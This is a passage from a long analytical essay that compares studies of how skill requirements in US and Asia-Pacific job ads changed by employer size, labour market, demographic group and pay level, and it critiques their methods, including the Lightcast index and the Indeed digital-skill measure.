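In their draft, last revised in December 2023, Tong and colleagues measured an employer's size by its number of job ads. Among employers with more than ten ads a year, they counted the top 10% as large and the rest as small. They split local labour markets the same way, so about 65 of the 652 commuting zones (groups of counties in which most residents also work) counted as large.

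The number of ads is a rough guide to an employer's size. A restaurant chain that loses staff quickly advertises all the time and counts as large, while a manufacturer with just as many employees but little turnover may count as small.

Tong and colleagues then sorted the ads into four sets, such as large employers in small markets. They identified each occupation's core skills separately in each set and calculated the change from 2010 to 2018, so one occupation could have up to four scores. Scores have to be compared within the same occupation because a small market could otherwise appear to change more just because it had more farm workers and fewer programmers.

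### More change in small firms and small markets

In the published article, occupations changed more at small employers than at large ones (effect size 0.53) and more in small labour markets than in large ones (0.48). An effect size of this kind normally gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By the same rough bell-curve conversion used for skill level, a score picked at random from the small employers would be higher than one from the large employers about 65% of the time.

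The draft's regressions point the same way, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers describe an occupation's skills. When they used core skills, large employers scored 0.027 lower than small ones for the same occupation, and large markets scored 0.046 lower than small markets. When Tong and colleagues used all skills, weighted by how often employers requested them, the gaps shrank to 0.006 and 0.009, about a fifth as large but still statistically significant.

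Noise probably explains some of the drop. The 65 or so largest commuting zones may well have more ads than the other 587 combined, which would leave fewer ads per occupation in the small markets. A small number of ads inflates the scores, though probably by less when the calculation uses all the skills.

The figure of 0.046 for large markets is also unreliable because it comes from a regression that controls for employer concentration, the extent to which a few employers place most of the ads. Without that control, the gap is 0.019. Small markets nearly always have more concentrated hiring, so the effects of market size and concentration are hard to separate. The regression even estimates that concentration goes with less skill change, the opposite of what Tong and colleagues found when they compared different occupations. They also suggest that this is because the two effects are hard to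 separate.

An employer's size is also a very poor predictor of how much its own skill requirements changed. In the regressions on firms' average skill change within a local market, size explains at most 0.2% of the variation. The effect of size can still be moderate, because averages over thousands of firms can differ clearly even when individual firms vary enormously. Small employers as a whole might therefore still be a sensible target for training subsidies.

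### Catching up with large employers

Tong and colleagues also measured how far apart the skill requirements of the same occupation were at large and small employers. The gap was smaller in 2018 than in 2010, as was the gap between large and small labour markets. They conclude that small employers and small markets were catching up. For example, if a hospital chain already asked for skills in electronic medical records in 2010 and a small clinic began to ask for them in 2015, the clinic's ads would change more and the two would become more alike.

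The first version of the draft, from January 2021, emphasized a different idea, that large organizations protect jobs, especially low-skilled ones, from unstable requirements because they have more control over the skills around each job. This protection could explain why large firms changed less, but not why small firms became more like them. The narrowing gap therefore fits the catching-up explanation better.

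The gap could also have narrowed without any employer changing its requirements. As online advertising grew, the noise in the distances would have shrunk, so two groups of employers with identical requirements would seem to converge. The employers in each group also changed, because the comparison, unlike Deming and Noray's, does not follow the same employers over time. A small firm that did not advertise online in 2010 could appear in the 2018 data.

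### Two ways to assign skill change to groups

Because job ads do not include who was hired, Tong and colleagues estimated re-skilling pressure on women, men, white workers and non-white workers by combining each occupation's score with data on who works in it. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so any difference between groups comes from the occupations they hold. Neither of the methods below can detect different demands on women and men in the same occupation.

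In the draft, Tong and colleagues assigned an occupation to a group if the group was over-represented there, meaning that its share of the occupation's workers was at least 1.5 times its share of all workers. They also divided the occupations into five skill levels by skill count and averaged the occupations' scores for each combination of group and skill level. Low-skilled occupations in which non-white men were over-represented had the highest average.

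In the published version, they used every occupation and weighted it by the group's employment:

Pressure on a group = sum over all occupations of (share of the group's workers in the occupation × the occupation's skill change)

An occupation that employs 5% of all working women has a weight of 5% in the women's average, even if most of its workers are men. By this calculation, women and non-white workers face higher pressure than men and white workers.

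A made-up workforce of 100 men and 100 women shows how the two methods can disagree. Each group is half the workforce, so it counts as over-represented where it holds at least 75% of the jobs.

| Occupation | Skill change | Men | Women | Over-represented group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 0.10 | 5 | 0 | Men |
| Software developers | 0.02 | 50 | 10 | Men |
| Nurses | 0.03 | 5 | 20 | Women |
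| Shop assistants | 0.06 | 40 | 70 | Neither |

The draft's method gives men a score of 0.06, the average for roofers and software developers, and women a score of 0.03, based only on nurses. Men therefore seem to face twice as much pressure. Weighting by employment reverses the order, giving about 0.04 for men and 0.05 for women.

One reason is that the draft's method ignores mixed occupations. In the example, shop work employs 70 of the 100 women but counts for neither group. The real thresholds are also high. Women were 46.9% of employed people in 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. With a factor of 1.5, an occupation would count for women as a whole only if they held about 70% of its jobs, and for men only if they held almost 80%.

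The other reason is that the draft's method gives every occupation the same influence, so five roofers raise the men's average as much as 50 developers lower it. The official classification has separate codes for many small, mostly male building trades, such as roofers, glaziers and plasterers. Construction was among the groups that changed most in Tong and colleagues' ranking. Weighting by employment also reduces the influence of small occupations, whose scores are the noisiest.

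The two results also cover different populations, since the draft's result is about non-white men in low-skilled occupations and the published averages cover a group's workers at every skill level. Both could be true, because non-white men in low-skilled jobs could face the most pressure of any subgroup even if women face more than men on average. For deciding where to direct training money, the employment-weighted average is the better guide to a group as a whole, but it can hide a smaller group under much more pressure.

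The finding about women is somewhat surprising, because 44.0% of employed women worked in management, professional and related occupations in 2018, compared with 36.6% of employed men, according to the Bureau's *Employed persons by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex*. This category includes the management, business and computer occupations that changed least, so women's higher average must come from elsewhere, perhaps from large service and office occupations or from professional jobs in other fields.

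The change of method altered the conclusion about sex more than the conclusion about race. The draft's closing paragraph lists people of color, but not women, among those who bear a disproportionate burden. The University of Chicago's summary of the published article names both women and minorities. Non-white workers face more pressure in both versions, so that result is more dependable than the one about women.

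A different measure of skill change can also reverse the result for women. *Skill Change By Gender* (Hatton, Taska and colleagues, 2022) used a Lightcast index that scores occupations by how much the skills in their ads had changed over five years. Men held most of the jobs in each of the 15 occupations that changed most, including data engineers and web developers. Among occupations that required at least a bachelor's degree, those with more women tended to change less. Deming and Noray's ranking similarly has technology jobs at the top.

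Hatton and colleagues describe slower skill change in women's occupations as a possible barrier to moving into technical careers, whereas Tong and colleagues treat faster change mainly as a burden on workers. Whether women are at a disadvantage therefore depends partly on whether new requirements burden workers or give them a chance to learn skills employers will pay for.

### A map of automation risk

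The University of Chicago's summary includes a map that links small labour markets to automation risk. The map covers the 47,990 US locations that had at least three job ads in data from January and October 2018. Each location's risk is the average of the estimated automation risks of the occupations advertised there, weighted by their share of ads. Smaller markets tended to have higher risk, with a correlation of −0.11 between risk and the logarithm of market size.

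That correlation means market size explains about 1% of the variation in risk. The summary's claim that smaller markets face "disproportionately higher exposure to computerisation" is strongly worded for so weak a relationship. Random error may partly explain the weakness, since the score for a location with three ads is based on at most three occupations. Because the score is an average and not a distance, such error is more likely to hide a relationship than create one. The map also has far more locations than there are commuting zones, so a suburb of a large city can count as a small market.

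The risk estimates come from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine learning researchers, they read O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether computer-controlled equipment of the time could perform all of each occupation's tasks, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if the equipment could and 0 if not, and did this only for the occupations they were most confident about.

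An algorithm then extended these judgments to all 702 occupations in their data. It learned from the 70 labelled examples how the labels related to nine O*NET variables, which describe what Frey and Osborne considered hard to automate, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. It then estimated the probability that each occupation would have received a 1. For occupations outside the 70, the score therefore predicts the label the experts would have given, not whether the occupation was automated.

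Choosing only clear cases made the labels more reliable, but it left the algorithm with less information about occupations where experts would hesitate. The labels also recorded only whether machines could do the whole job, so an occupation in which software takes over a third of the tasks would get a 0, although its workers might have a lot to learn. The summary nevertheless treats higher automation risk as a sign of greater potential upskilling pressure. The map contains no measure of skill change, so it can't be used to test that link.

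Frank, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, found a much stronger relationship with the same risk scores. They used official employment figures from 2014 for about 380 US urban areas instead of job ads for thousands of small places. The correlation between city size and expected impact was −0.53. The expected share of jobs affected was 60% in the 50 largest cities and 65% in the 50 smallest. Small cities had relatively more cashiers, whose work scored as easy to automate, and fewer software developers.

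Frank and colleagues then replaced Frey and Osborne's scores with more cautious estimates from an OECD study. The correlation weakened to −0.26. Smaller cities still had higher risk, but the size of the difference depended on which estimates they used.

Estimates for generative AI show the opposite pattern. According to Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ*, average AI exposure is 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere. In San Jose, 43% of workers could see generative AI affect at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Exposure differs because office work such as coding and analysis, which scores high in these estimates, is concentrated in large cities.

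Smaller places may still be worse off when judged by how hard it is for workers to adjust, rather than by exposure alone. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines AI exposure with an index of how easily workers in each occupation could move to another job, based on their savings, age, the density of the local labour market and how transferable the occupation's skills are. About 6.1 million workers had high exposure and a low capacity to adapt. Most were in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86% were women. Their share of the workforce was highest in smaller metropolitan areas, especially college towns and state capitals.

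## Whether low-paid jobs are becoming more like high-paid ones

A large change in an occupation's skills can make the job more skilled, less skilled or just different. Upskilling is a change towards the requirements of higher-skilled occupations, and deskilling is the reverse. A food factory that starts asking batchmakers for database skills may be upskilling the job, while a shop that installs tills that calculate customers' change needs less skill from its cashiers. Both changes would raise an occupation's skill change score.

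Two studies seem to disagree about the direction of change. Tong and colleagues found that lower-skilled occupations became more like higher-skilled ones between 2010 and 2018. Cantillan and Bucca (2026), in *Structurally Conditioned Diffusion Reproduces Skills-Based Stratification*, found that from 2015 to 2024 higher-paid occupations were the most likely to add thinking and social requirements, while physical requirements spread mostly to lower-paid ones.

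### The narrowing gap in job ads

In their draft, Tong and colleagues divided the occupations into higher-skilled and lower-skilled groups in three separate ways, by skill count, by pay and by whether employers asked for a college education. For each occupation, they found the most similar occupation in the other group and measured the distance between the two. The skill gap is the average of these distances, and it narrowed between 2010 and 2018 under all three definitions.

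According to the published article, the average distance fell by 0.020 to 0.025, with an effect size of 0.76 (the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls). If the falls follow a bell curve, about 78% of occupations had a closer counterpart in the other group in 2018 than in 2010.

Each occupation is compared only with its nearest higher-skilled occupation, so the gap mostly measures differences between similar jobs. Bookkeepers are probably compared with accountants, and nursing assistants with nurses. The gap between pairs like these could close while the jobs of dishwashers and lawyers remained as different as before.

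Tong and colleagues interpret the narrowing gap as upskilling, but the gap would also narrow if higher-skilled occupations had become more like lower-skilled ones. They found that lower-skilled occupations changed more, so those occupations probably account for most of the narrowing, though they could have changed a lot without becoming more like higher-skilled ones. A direct test would compare lower-skilled occupations in 2010 and 2018 with higher-skilled occupations as they were in 2010, and check whether the lower-skilled ones had moved closer.

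Occupations at all skill levels may also have become more alike. Pew Research Center's *In a technology-driven era, social and fundamental skills still reign supreme* reports that social, fundamental and managerial skills became more important in most occupations between about 1990 and 2018. If nearly every employer starts to ask for communication skills, the skill requirements of any two groups of occupations will tend to become more similar.

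Longer skill lists can have the same effect. Suppose two occupations have k core skills each and none in common. Any two skills in the same occupation have similarity s, and any two from different occupations have similarity c. The distance between the occupations is then:

Distance = 1 − (k × c) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × s)

If the average similarity is 0.3 between skills within an occupation and 0.2 between skills in different occupations, the distance between two occupations is 0.55 when each has 5 core skills and 0.46 when each has 10, even though the skills are no more alike. Core lists probably grew as more employers advertised online, and the extra ads would also have shrunk the distances by reducing noise. Researchers could estimate how much of the narrowing is unrelated to skill level by splitting the occupations into two random groups and measuring the gap between them in both years.

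### Towards machines, but not necessarily upwards

Tong and colleagues also tried to identify what occupations were moving towards. In the draft, they broke the skill embeddings down into 210 components, called skill atoms, and compared how much each contributed to an occupation in 2010 and in 2018. For casino card dealers, the contribution of hospitality fell most and that of big data processing rose most. Two people then labelled each component as related to humans or to machines. Across all occupations, machine-related components tended to become more important, while human-related ones tended to become less important.

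This change has a direction, but not from low-skilled to high-skilled work. A warehouse worker who follows instructions from a handheld scanner uses more technology than before and may make fewer decisions. The published article is more cautious than the draft. It gives a few examples, such as power plant operators, whose job ads began to list environmental auditing, and leaves a systematic study to future work.

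Tong and colleagues also changed their view of what the narrowing means for workers. They warned in the draft abstract that differences in skill change "tend to widen the economic divide", but wrote in the published abstract that these differences may narrow gaps in job quality and prospects. The main findings about skill level barely changed between the two versions, so the more hopeful reading depends on what happens to workers after the ads change, which job ads do not record.

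### Which requirements spread to better-paid jobs

Cantillan and Bucca, sociologists at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, used O*NET instead of job ads. They compared its 2015 and 2024 scores for 873 occupations on 161 skills, abilities and areas of knowledge.

They counted an occupation as specialized in a requirement if the requirement's importance, relative to the occupation's other requirements, was at least as high as in the economy as a whole. They then listed the cases, about 17.3 million, in which one occupation was specialized in a requirement in 2015 and another was not. If the second occupation had become specialized by 2024, they counted the requirement as having spread, upward if the second occupation paid more than the first and downward if it paid less. They used 2015 wages throughout so that taking up a requirement could not change an occupation's rank.

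| Type of requirement | Spread upward | Spread downward |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and social | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Sensory and physical | 10.3% | 19.5% |

Cantillan and Bucca describe requirements as spreading between occupations, but they acknowledge that they did not observe one occupation copying another. If hotel managers take up a requirement that 300 other occupations already had, the data contain 300 cases, one for each of those occupations. A case counts as upward if the other occupation is worse paid than hotel managers and downward if it is better paid. Every case is therefore upward for the best-paid occupation and downward for the worst-paid. As a result, the table mainly shows that better-paid occupations were more likely to take up thinking and social requirements, and worse-paid occupations to take up physical ones.

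Cantillan and Bucca explain this by the related skills, tools and routines an occupation already has. In a well-paid job, these usually make a new thinking requirement useful. Nothing prevents the job from adding a physical requirement, but little in the work makes one useful, which they call "structural indifference". Requirements that depend on many others are also harder to add. This matters less for thinking skills in well-paid jobs, which already have most of the supporting skills, so foundational skills such as deductive reasoning and systems analysis spread upward most readily.

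The explanation is plausible, but the data are not a direct test of it, and the same rates also fit another explanation. In an earlier presentation of the work, Cantillan and Bucca (2025) attributed the same kind of pattern to imitation. They argued that organizations see cognitive skills as portable and copy them, but see physical skills as tied to their setting.

Cantillan and Bucca also estimated the effect of the pay gap between two occupations after adjusting for how similar their work was and for differences between occupations and skills. For thinking and social requirements taken together, the adjusted effects were similar in both directions, so much of the difference between 20.7% and 14.9% may come from the occupations themselves. The paper reports the physical results inconsistently. One passage gives −0.82 as the effect of a downward move and an upward effect indistinguishable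 from zero, while another gives −0.82 as the upward effect and −0.14 as the downward one. Both versions imply that physical requirements tend to end up in worse-paid jobs, but the unadjusted percentages are safer evidence.

They also argue that middle-paid jobs are losing thinking requirements to better-paid ones. The percentages cannot support this, because they cover only occupations that gained a specialization.

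### How far the two findings conflict

Cantillan and Bucca say their results are in "productive tension" with those of Tong and colleagues. In their view, job ads record what employers hope for, while O*NET records what jobs actually come to require. For example, an employer may ask for database skills but hire someone without them.

This can explain only part of the difference, because some of the upskilling in ads has real effects. According to the 2025 version of *No Longer Qualified?*, the share of ads asking for a bachelor's degree rose by nearly 11 percentage points within occupations between 2007 and 2010, and on average only a tenth of the increase had reversed by 2019. Where the requirement persisted, unemployed people without degrees were less likely to find work, so employers were evidently enforcing at least some of these requirements.

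The OECD found that adults with low qualifications were using more numeracy, computer and influencing skills at work, which narrowed the gap with better-qualified workers. Most of the change happened within occupations. The finding concerns workers' qualifications rather than the pay of their jobs, but it is hard to dismiss as employers exaggerating skill requirements in job advertisements.

The two findings are also compatible as they stand, because the studies measure different things.

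| | Tong and colleagues | Cantillan and Bucca |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Job ads | O*NET scores |
| Years | 2010–2018 | 2015–2024 |
| Yardstick | Skill count, pay or education | Pay |
| Question | Did the two groups become more alike? | Which occupations took up which requirements? |

A low-paid job can become more like a high-paid one even when the high-paid job gains more thinking requirements. Suppose warehouse jobs gain one, such as data analysis, and financial managers' jobs gain three. Data analysis is unlike anything the warehouse jobs required before, so it makes them much more like office work. The managers' jobs hardly change, because the three additions resemble what managers already did.

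The cutoff for specialization widens the difference between the studies. Suppose a job counts as taking up a requirement only when its relative importance reaches 1. A rise from 0.95 to 1.05 in a well-paid job would count, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in a low-paid job would not, even though it is three times as large. Well-paid jobs tend to be closer to the cutoff for thinking skills because they already use many similar ones. Cantillan and Bucca got the same pattern with cutoffs of 0.9 and 1.1, but the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would not count under either.

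The findings still conflict on physical requirements. If low-paid jobs keep adding them and high-paid jobs do not, the two groups should become less alike in that respect. This is hard to reconcile with the narrowing gap that Tong and colleagues found, unless the thinking skills that low-paid jobs gained outweighed it. The trend may also have changed, since the periods studied overlap by only three years. Cantillan and Bucca calculated how similar occupations were in 2015. Repeating their calculation with the 2024 scores would show whether low-paid and high-paid jobs had also become more alike in O*NET.

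The disagreement is smaller when skill level is defined by pay, because pay explains little of the skill change in the ads. Averages for whole occupations can also hide movement in both directions. In *Are Occupations “Bundles of Skills”?*, Labussière and Bol (2026) found in millions of UK ads that skills differed greatly between jobs with the same occupation code, and that these differences affected pay independently of occupation.

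The same job can be upskilling when skill is measured by proficiency and deskilling when it is measured by the number of skills required. Using O*NET data for 2011 to 2025, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi found in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (2026) that occupations more exposed to AI came to require greater proficiency in some capabilities but a narrower range of them overall.

### Whether higher pay followed

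Tong and colleagues hope that workers who learn the new skills will become more productive and earn more, especially if they have bargaining power. They point out that low-wage workers' pay has grown quickly in recent years. That growth is consistent with their account, but other causes match its timing better.

The largest gains in low pay came after their data end. In *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*, the economist Arindrajit Dube reports that pay at the 10th percentile (a tenth of workers earn less) rose by around 15% after inflation between 2019 and 2024, more than in the previous 40 years combined. Median pay rose by around 6%. Dube attributes the gains at the bottom to a historically tight labour market, in which employers compete for scarce workers. Gould, DeCourcy and colleagues at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank that supports higher minimum wages,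 also credit policy decisions.

Tong and colleagues found that skill change slowed as unemployment fell. If so, low-wage workers made their biggest gains when employers were asking for fewer new skills.

EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* reports that pay at the 10th percentile fell in 2025 but was still 15.0% higher than in 2019, compared with 7.4% at the 90th percentile. Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* found that low-wage workers had kept most of their relative gains through November 2025. Upskilling would produce lasting gains, but minimum wages could also produce them.

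Comparing occupations gives better evidence than comparing pay levels over time. *Skill requirements in job advertisements* (2022) reviews research in which ads that listed more skills offered higher pay, even within the same occupation and firm. Because this research compares jobs at one time, it does not show that a job's pay rises when its requirements do.

David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, followed 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They scored the expertise each task required by how rare and specialized the words in its official description were, then identified the tasks each occupation had gained or lost. When an occupation's remaining work needed more expertise, its pay tended to rise and its employment to fall relative to other occupations, and the reverse happened when the work needed less.

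Their main example compares how computers changed two clerical jobs. Computers took over the simpler bookkeeping of accounting clerks, who were left with more problem-solving. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more demanding tasks, such as checking stock against records, and left them to count and move goods.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
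|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson argue that rising expertise raises pay partly because fewer people can do the job. They accept that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk could do more and firms did not need much more bookkeeping.

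If Tong and colleagues are right that low-paid jobs are upskilling, this research suggests that pay in those jobs should rise. But the people who earn the higher pay may not be the ones who held the jobs before. *No Longer Qualified?* cites a study by Braxton and Taska of workers who lost their jobs when their occupation had come to demand more skills, and who had large earnings losses as they moved to lower-paying work. The occupation's average pay doesn't include these workers, because they have left it.

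## Job ads since 2019: two measures, two answers

The job ads that Tong and colleagues studied end in 2018, and those that Deming and Noray studied end in 2019, before the pandemic and before most employers had heard of generative AI. Two analyses of newer ads disagree in a similar way. Lightcast, whose data both teams used, found that technical jobs changed most in the United States between 2021 and 2024. Indeed Hiring Lab, working with the Asian Development Bank, found that demand for digital skills in six Asia-Pacific economies grew most in occupations that had required few of them.

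### Lightcast's Skill Disruption Index

Lightcast's *The Speed of Skill Change*, published in January 2025, ranks 599 US occupations by the Skill Disruption Index, which measures skill change, not job losses. The method comes from Deming and Noray, as an earlier edition acknowledged (Sigelman, Taska and colleagues, 2022, *Shifting Skills, Moving Targets, and Remaking the Workforce*).

For each of more than 32,000 skills, Lightcast compares the share of an occupation's ads that asked for it in 2021 with the share at the end of 2024. It then gives extra weight to skills that command higher pay and to skills in demand across many occupations. Finally, it adds up the results for each occupation and rescales them to run from 0 to 100. The appendix to *The Speed of Skill Change* does not give the size of the weights, but in its simplest form the calculation is:

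Score = sum over all skills of | share in 2024 − share in 2021 | × pay weight × spread weight, rescaled to 0–100

Sigelman and colleagues explain the pay weight by noting that employers may ask for Microsoft Word more often without paying more for it, whereas a new request for Python might raise a job's salary. The weight suits a company that advises employers on which skills to look for, but it complicates comparisons between low-paid and high-paid jobs. Skills that command high pay are presumably more common in ads for high-paid jobs, so the same rise in requests counts for more there. Pay then affects both how jobs are ranked and how much their skills appear to change. Skill count affected both in Tong and colleagues' study, but it pushed the result in the opposite direction. Like Deming and Noray's sum, the index also gives an advantage to occupations with long skill lists.

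### Which jobs changed between 2021 and 2024

According to *The Speed of Skill Change*, the average job had 32% of its skills change in three years. The figure was 75% for the quarter of occupations that changed most and 8% for the quarter that changed least. The table gives scores for some occupations, with the three lowest taken from a chart because the full list stops at 15.4.

| Occupation | Skill Disruption Index, 2021–2024 |
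|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 93.7 |
| Web developers | 84.8 |
| Data scientists | 70.7 |
| Computer programmers | 70.1 |
| Animal trainers | 66.3 |
| Delivery workers | 57.3 |
| Accountants | 39.0 |
| Lawyers | 38.1 |
| Warehouse workers | 35.8 |
| Food production workers | 32.6 |
| Cashiers | 27.5 |
| Nurse anesthetists | 20.5 |
| Retail sales associates | 19.8 |
| Elementary school teachers | 19.5 |
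| Registered nurses | 16.9 |
| Drywall installers | 10 |
| Cooks | 7 |
| Dishwashers | 7 |

Programmers score about twice as high as food production workers, the closest match to Tong and colleagues' batchmakers. Lightcast notes that the least changed jobs tend to be physical and to require less education. But scores don't rise steadily with education. Registered nurses and schoolteachers score lower than cashiers, and nurse anesthetists, who need a graduate degree, score about the same as retail sales associates. Many of these exceptions are in licensed professions, where employers have less need to list skills in their ads.

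Some of the high scores look doubtful. Animal trainers score 68.2, close to software developers, and immigration and customs inspectors score 73.1. Nearly all US customs inspectors work for one federal agency, which could change the whole occupation's score by rewriting its standard ad. To guard against this, Sigelman and colleagues in 2022 counted the change in a skill at a tenth of its size if one employer accounted for 90% of the requests for it. The 2025 appendix does not mention this step. Occupations with few ads also tend to get inflated sums, just as they get inflated distances.

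A companion study of Britain, *The UK Skills Revolution* (2025), used the same index for the same years and found the same broad pattern. Skills changed most in information technology and least in transportation, and more in professional jobs with higher education requirements than in hands-on work. But the scores of individual occupations often differ widely between the two countries. On a 100-point scale, order processors score 74 in Britain and 38 in the United States, and probation officers score 71 and 31. Light truck drivers are among the ten least changed occupations in Britain but are above the middle of the US list. Gaps this large suggest that a single occupation's score is not very reliable, although working conditions also differ between countries.

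Lightcast sells the data behind the index, and its British study invites readers to subscribe, so the company benefits if employers believe that every job is changing quickly. This is a reason to be cautious about the headline percentages, but less so about the ranking, which resembles the one *When jobs change* reports for Europe. The European study also links its ads to a survey of workers, and shows that employees in fast-changing jobs are more likely to lack skills they need. This suggests that counting changes in ads captures some of the pressure on workers.

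### What counts as a changed skill

The 32% includes skills that became more common, so it is not the share of skills that employers replaced. Lightcast's *With Job Skills Evolving Faster than Ever* (2025), the press release for the study, warns that at least a third of what second-year college students are learning could be obsolete by graduation. The index does not support this warning. Sigelman and colleagues give the example of ads for marketing specialists. Between 2016 and 2021, the share that asked for social media skills rose from 21% to 36%, and the share that asked for digital marketing rose from 11% to 27%. Both count as changed skills, but a graduate who had learned them in 2016 would have been more employable in 2021.

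It is also unclear how Lightcast calculated the percentage. *The Speed of Skill Change* describes it as the average of the occupation scores, but the median score in the published list is 41.5, and none is below 15.4, so the lowest quarter cannot average 8. The company probably used the method of the 2022 edition, which counted how many of each occupation's 20 most requested skills had changed. The British study describes its own figure, 33%, this way.

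The top 20 skills in an occupation's job ads can change a lot even when the job changes little. *The UK Skills Revolution* gives the example of mobile app developers, the most changed occupation in Britain, who kept only 8 of their top 20 skills between 2021 and 2024. Requests for knowledge of APIs, the connections through which programs exchange data, fell from 14% of ads to 4%, while requests for business operations rose from 4% to 9%. Employers probably stopped mentioning APIs even though app developers still needed them. A skill can make the top 20 while appearing in fewer than one ad in ten, so a modest change in wording is enough to replace several entries.

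Tagging errors can add to this. *The Speed of Skill Change* reports that the share of US case worker ads listing a green skill rose from under 0.5% to 53% in three years. Case workers help people get social services, and few need to know about renewable energy. The software may have started tagging an ordinary phrase as an environmental skill.

### Whether the pace increased

Sigelman and colleagues found that 37% of the average job's top 20 skills changed between 2016 and 2021. Lightcast compares this with 32% over the next three years and concludes that change is accelerating. The average rate rose from 7.4 to 10.7 percentage points a year.

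Yearly rates are misleading here because some of the measured change would appear between any two years, however close together. Employers reword ads, and skills near the bottom of a top-20 list drop out and return. If, for example, this accounts for 25 percentage points in each period, the remaining change is 12 points in five years and 7 points in three, or about 2.4 and 2.3 points a year, so the acceleration disappears. Nobody has published the size of this background change, but comparing two random halves of one year's ads would show how much of it is due to chance.

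The two editions also differ in method. The list of skills grew from about 18,000 to more than 32,000, which gives employers more near-synonyms to switch between. The 2022 edition counted only ads that listed at least five skills, a rule that does not appear in the later appendix.

Even if the pace of skill change rose overall, it did not rise in the quarter of occupations that changed least. There, 13% of skills changed over five years and 8% over three, or about 2.6 points a year in both periods.

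### Digital requirements in six Asia-Pacific economies

Indeed Hiring Lab studied about 6 million ads from 2019 to 2024 in Australia, India, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore. It measured how digital each job was, rather than tracking thousands of skills. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, sorted the ads into four levels of digital skill. On average, 13% of ads required no digital skills, and 46% required basic skills, such as email and entering data in spreadsheets. Another 28% required intermediate skills, which range from managing online content to simple coding, and 13% required advanced skills, such as programming and cloud computing.

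Indeed then gave each job title a score from 0 (no ad required digital skills) to 1 (every ad required advanced ones). It divided the titles into low-digital, mid-digital and high-digital groups by their 2019 scores, with cutoffs at 0.33 and 0.67. It compared ads within the same job title and kept each title's weight constant, so growth in software jobs could not raise the average.

The largest changes were in the low-digital and mid-digital groups. In low-digital titles, the share of ads requiring no digital skills fell by 1.3 percentage points, and most of the offsetting increase was in ads requiring basic skills. In mid-digital titles, the share requiring intermediate skills rose by 2.6 points. High-digital titles hardly changed. In *Skills That Pay*, the working paper behind the article, Adrjan, Aoki and colleagues (2026) interpret the pattern as technology spreading widely across the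 labour market.

These are small changes for five years. About 45% of ads for low-digital titles required no digital skills in 2019, and that share fell by only 1.3 points. Scores rose more in some occupations, by 4 to 7 percentage points each in sports, education and construction, as coaches began to need video analysis tools and teachers began to need virtual classrooms. Most of the change came from what Indeed calls adoption, where an ad that would have required no digital skills now requires some, rather than upgrading, where the required level rises.

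A low-digital job is not necessarily low-skilled. The group includes nurses and tutors, and teaching usually requires a degree. Cleaning and food preparation, which are low-skilled by any of the definitions of skill level, hardly changed in the Indeed data. Cooks and dishwashers also have the lowest scores in the Lightcast data. The Indeed results therefore show that digital skills spread to jobs that had used few of them, not that low-skilled jobs changed most.

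### Less room to rise

A low starting score affects measured growth partly because the score can't exceed 1. A job title that scores 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, while one that scores 0.2 can rise by 0.8. Indeed attributes the small change in high-digital jobs to this ceiling. Once every ad for a software job requires advanced skills, the score doesn't change when employers switch from one advanced technology to another, however much developers have to learn.

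Measuring growth as a share of the remaining gap to the maximum can reverse the result. If one job title's digital score rises from 0.2 to 0.25 and another's from 0.9 to 0.95, both gain 0.05, but the first has closed about 6% of its gap and the second has closed half. Having room to rise does not guarantee a rise, as was the case in food preparation and cleaning.

Percentage growth rates have the opposite problem, because they exaggerate change from a low base. In Lightcast's British data, ads that mention generative AI grew by 3,355% between 2014 and 2024, from about 500 to 17,000, while those that mention machine learning grew by 355%, from 14,800 to 67,000. Machine learning gained three times as many ads, although its growth rate was about a tenth as high. Indeed avoids this problem by reporting changes in percentage points.

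When researchers group jobs by their starting level, chance can also make the lowest group seem to gain skills. Suppose that half of the ads for every job title require digital skills in both 2019 and 2024, and that the data contain 50 ads per title in each year. By chance, about one title in six would show 42% or less in 2019. Those titles would return to around 50% in 2024 and seem to have gained 8 points or more, although employers had changed nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

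Job titles that started with high scores by chance should fall for the same reason, so the small change in Indeed's high-digital group may hide some real growth. The effect is weaker for titles with many ads. Grouping titles by their average score over the whole period would largely remove it, as would grouping them by a random half of the 2019 ads and leaving that half out of the comparison.

### Why both results can hold

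Teaching appears near the bottom of Lightcast's list and near the top of Indeed's. The data come from different countries, but both results could hold even in one country. For example, a tenth of teaching ads might start to require a virtual classroom platform while nothing else changes. If Indeed's four levels are evenly spaced and these ads move from no digital skills to intermediate ones, teaching's score rises by nearly 7 percentage points. The same change adds only 0.1 to Lightcast's sum before weighting.

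Suppose every ad for software developers replaces four programming languages with four others. This adds 8 to Lightcast's sum. It adds nothing to Indeed's score, because the ads required advanced digital skills both before and after the change. Lightcast measures turnover across the whole list of skills, while Indeed measures growth in one kind of skill.

The pay weight probably widens the gap. Adrjan and colleagues compared ads with the same job title, adjusting for other requirements, and found that ads requiring basic digital skills offered about 4% more pay than ads requiring none. The premium was about 11% for intermediate skills and 26% for advanced ones. If Lightcast's weights are roughly proportional to premiums like these, a rise in requests for basic digital skills counts about a sixth as much as an equal rise in requests for advanced ones. The kind of change that Indeed found in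 construction and retail would then add little to the index.

### No distance measure for newer ads

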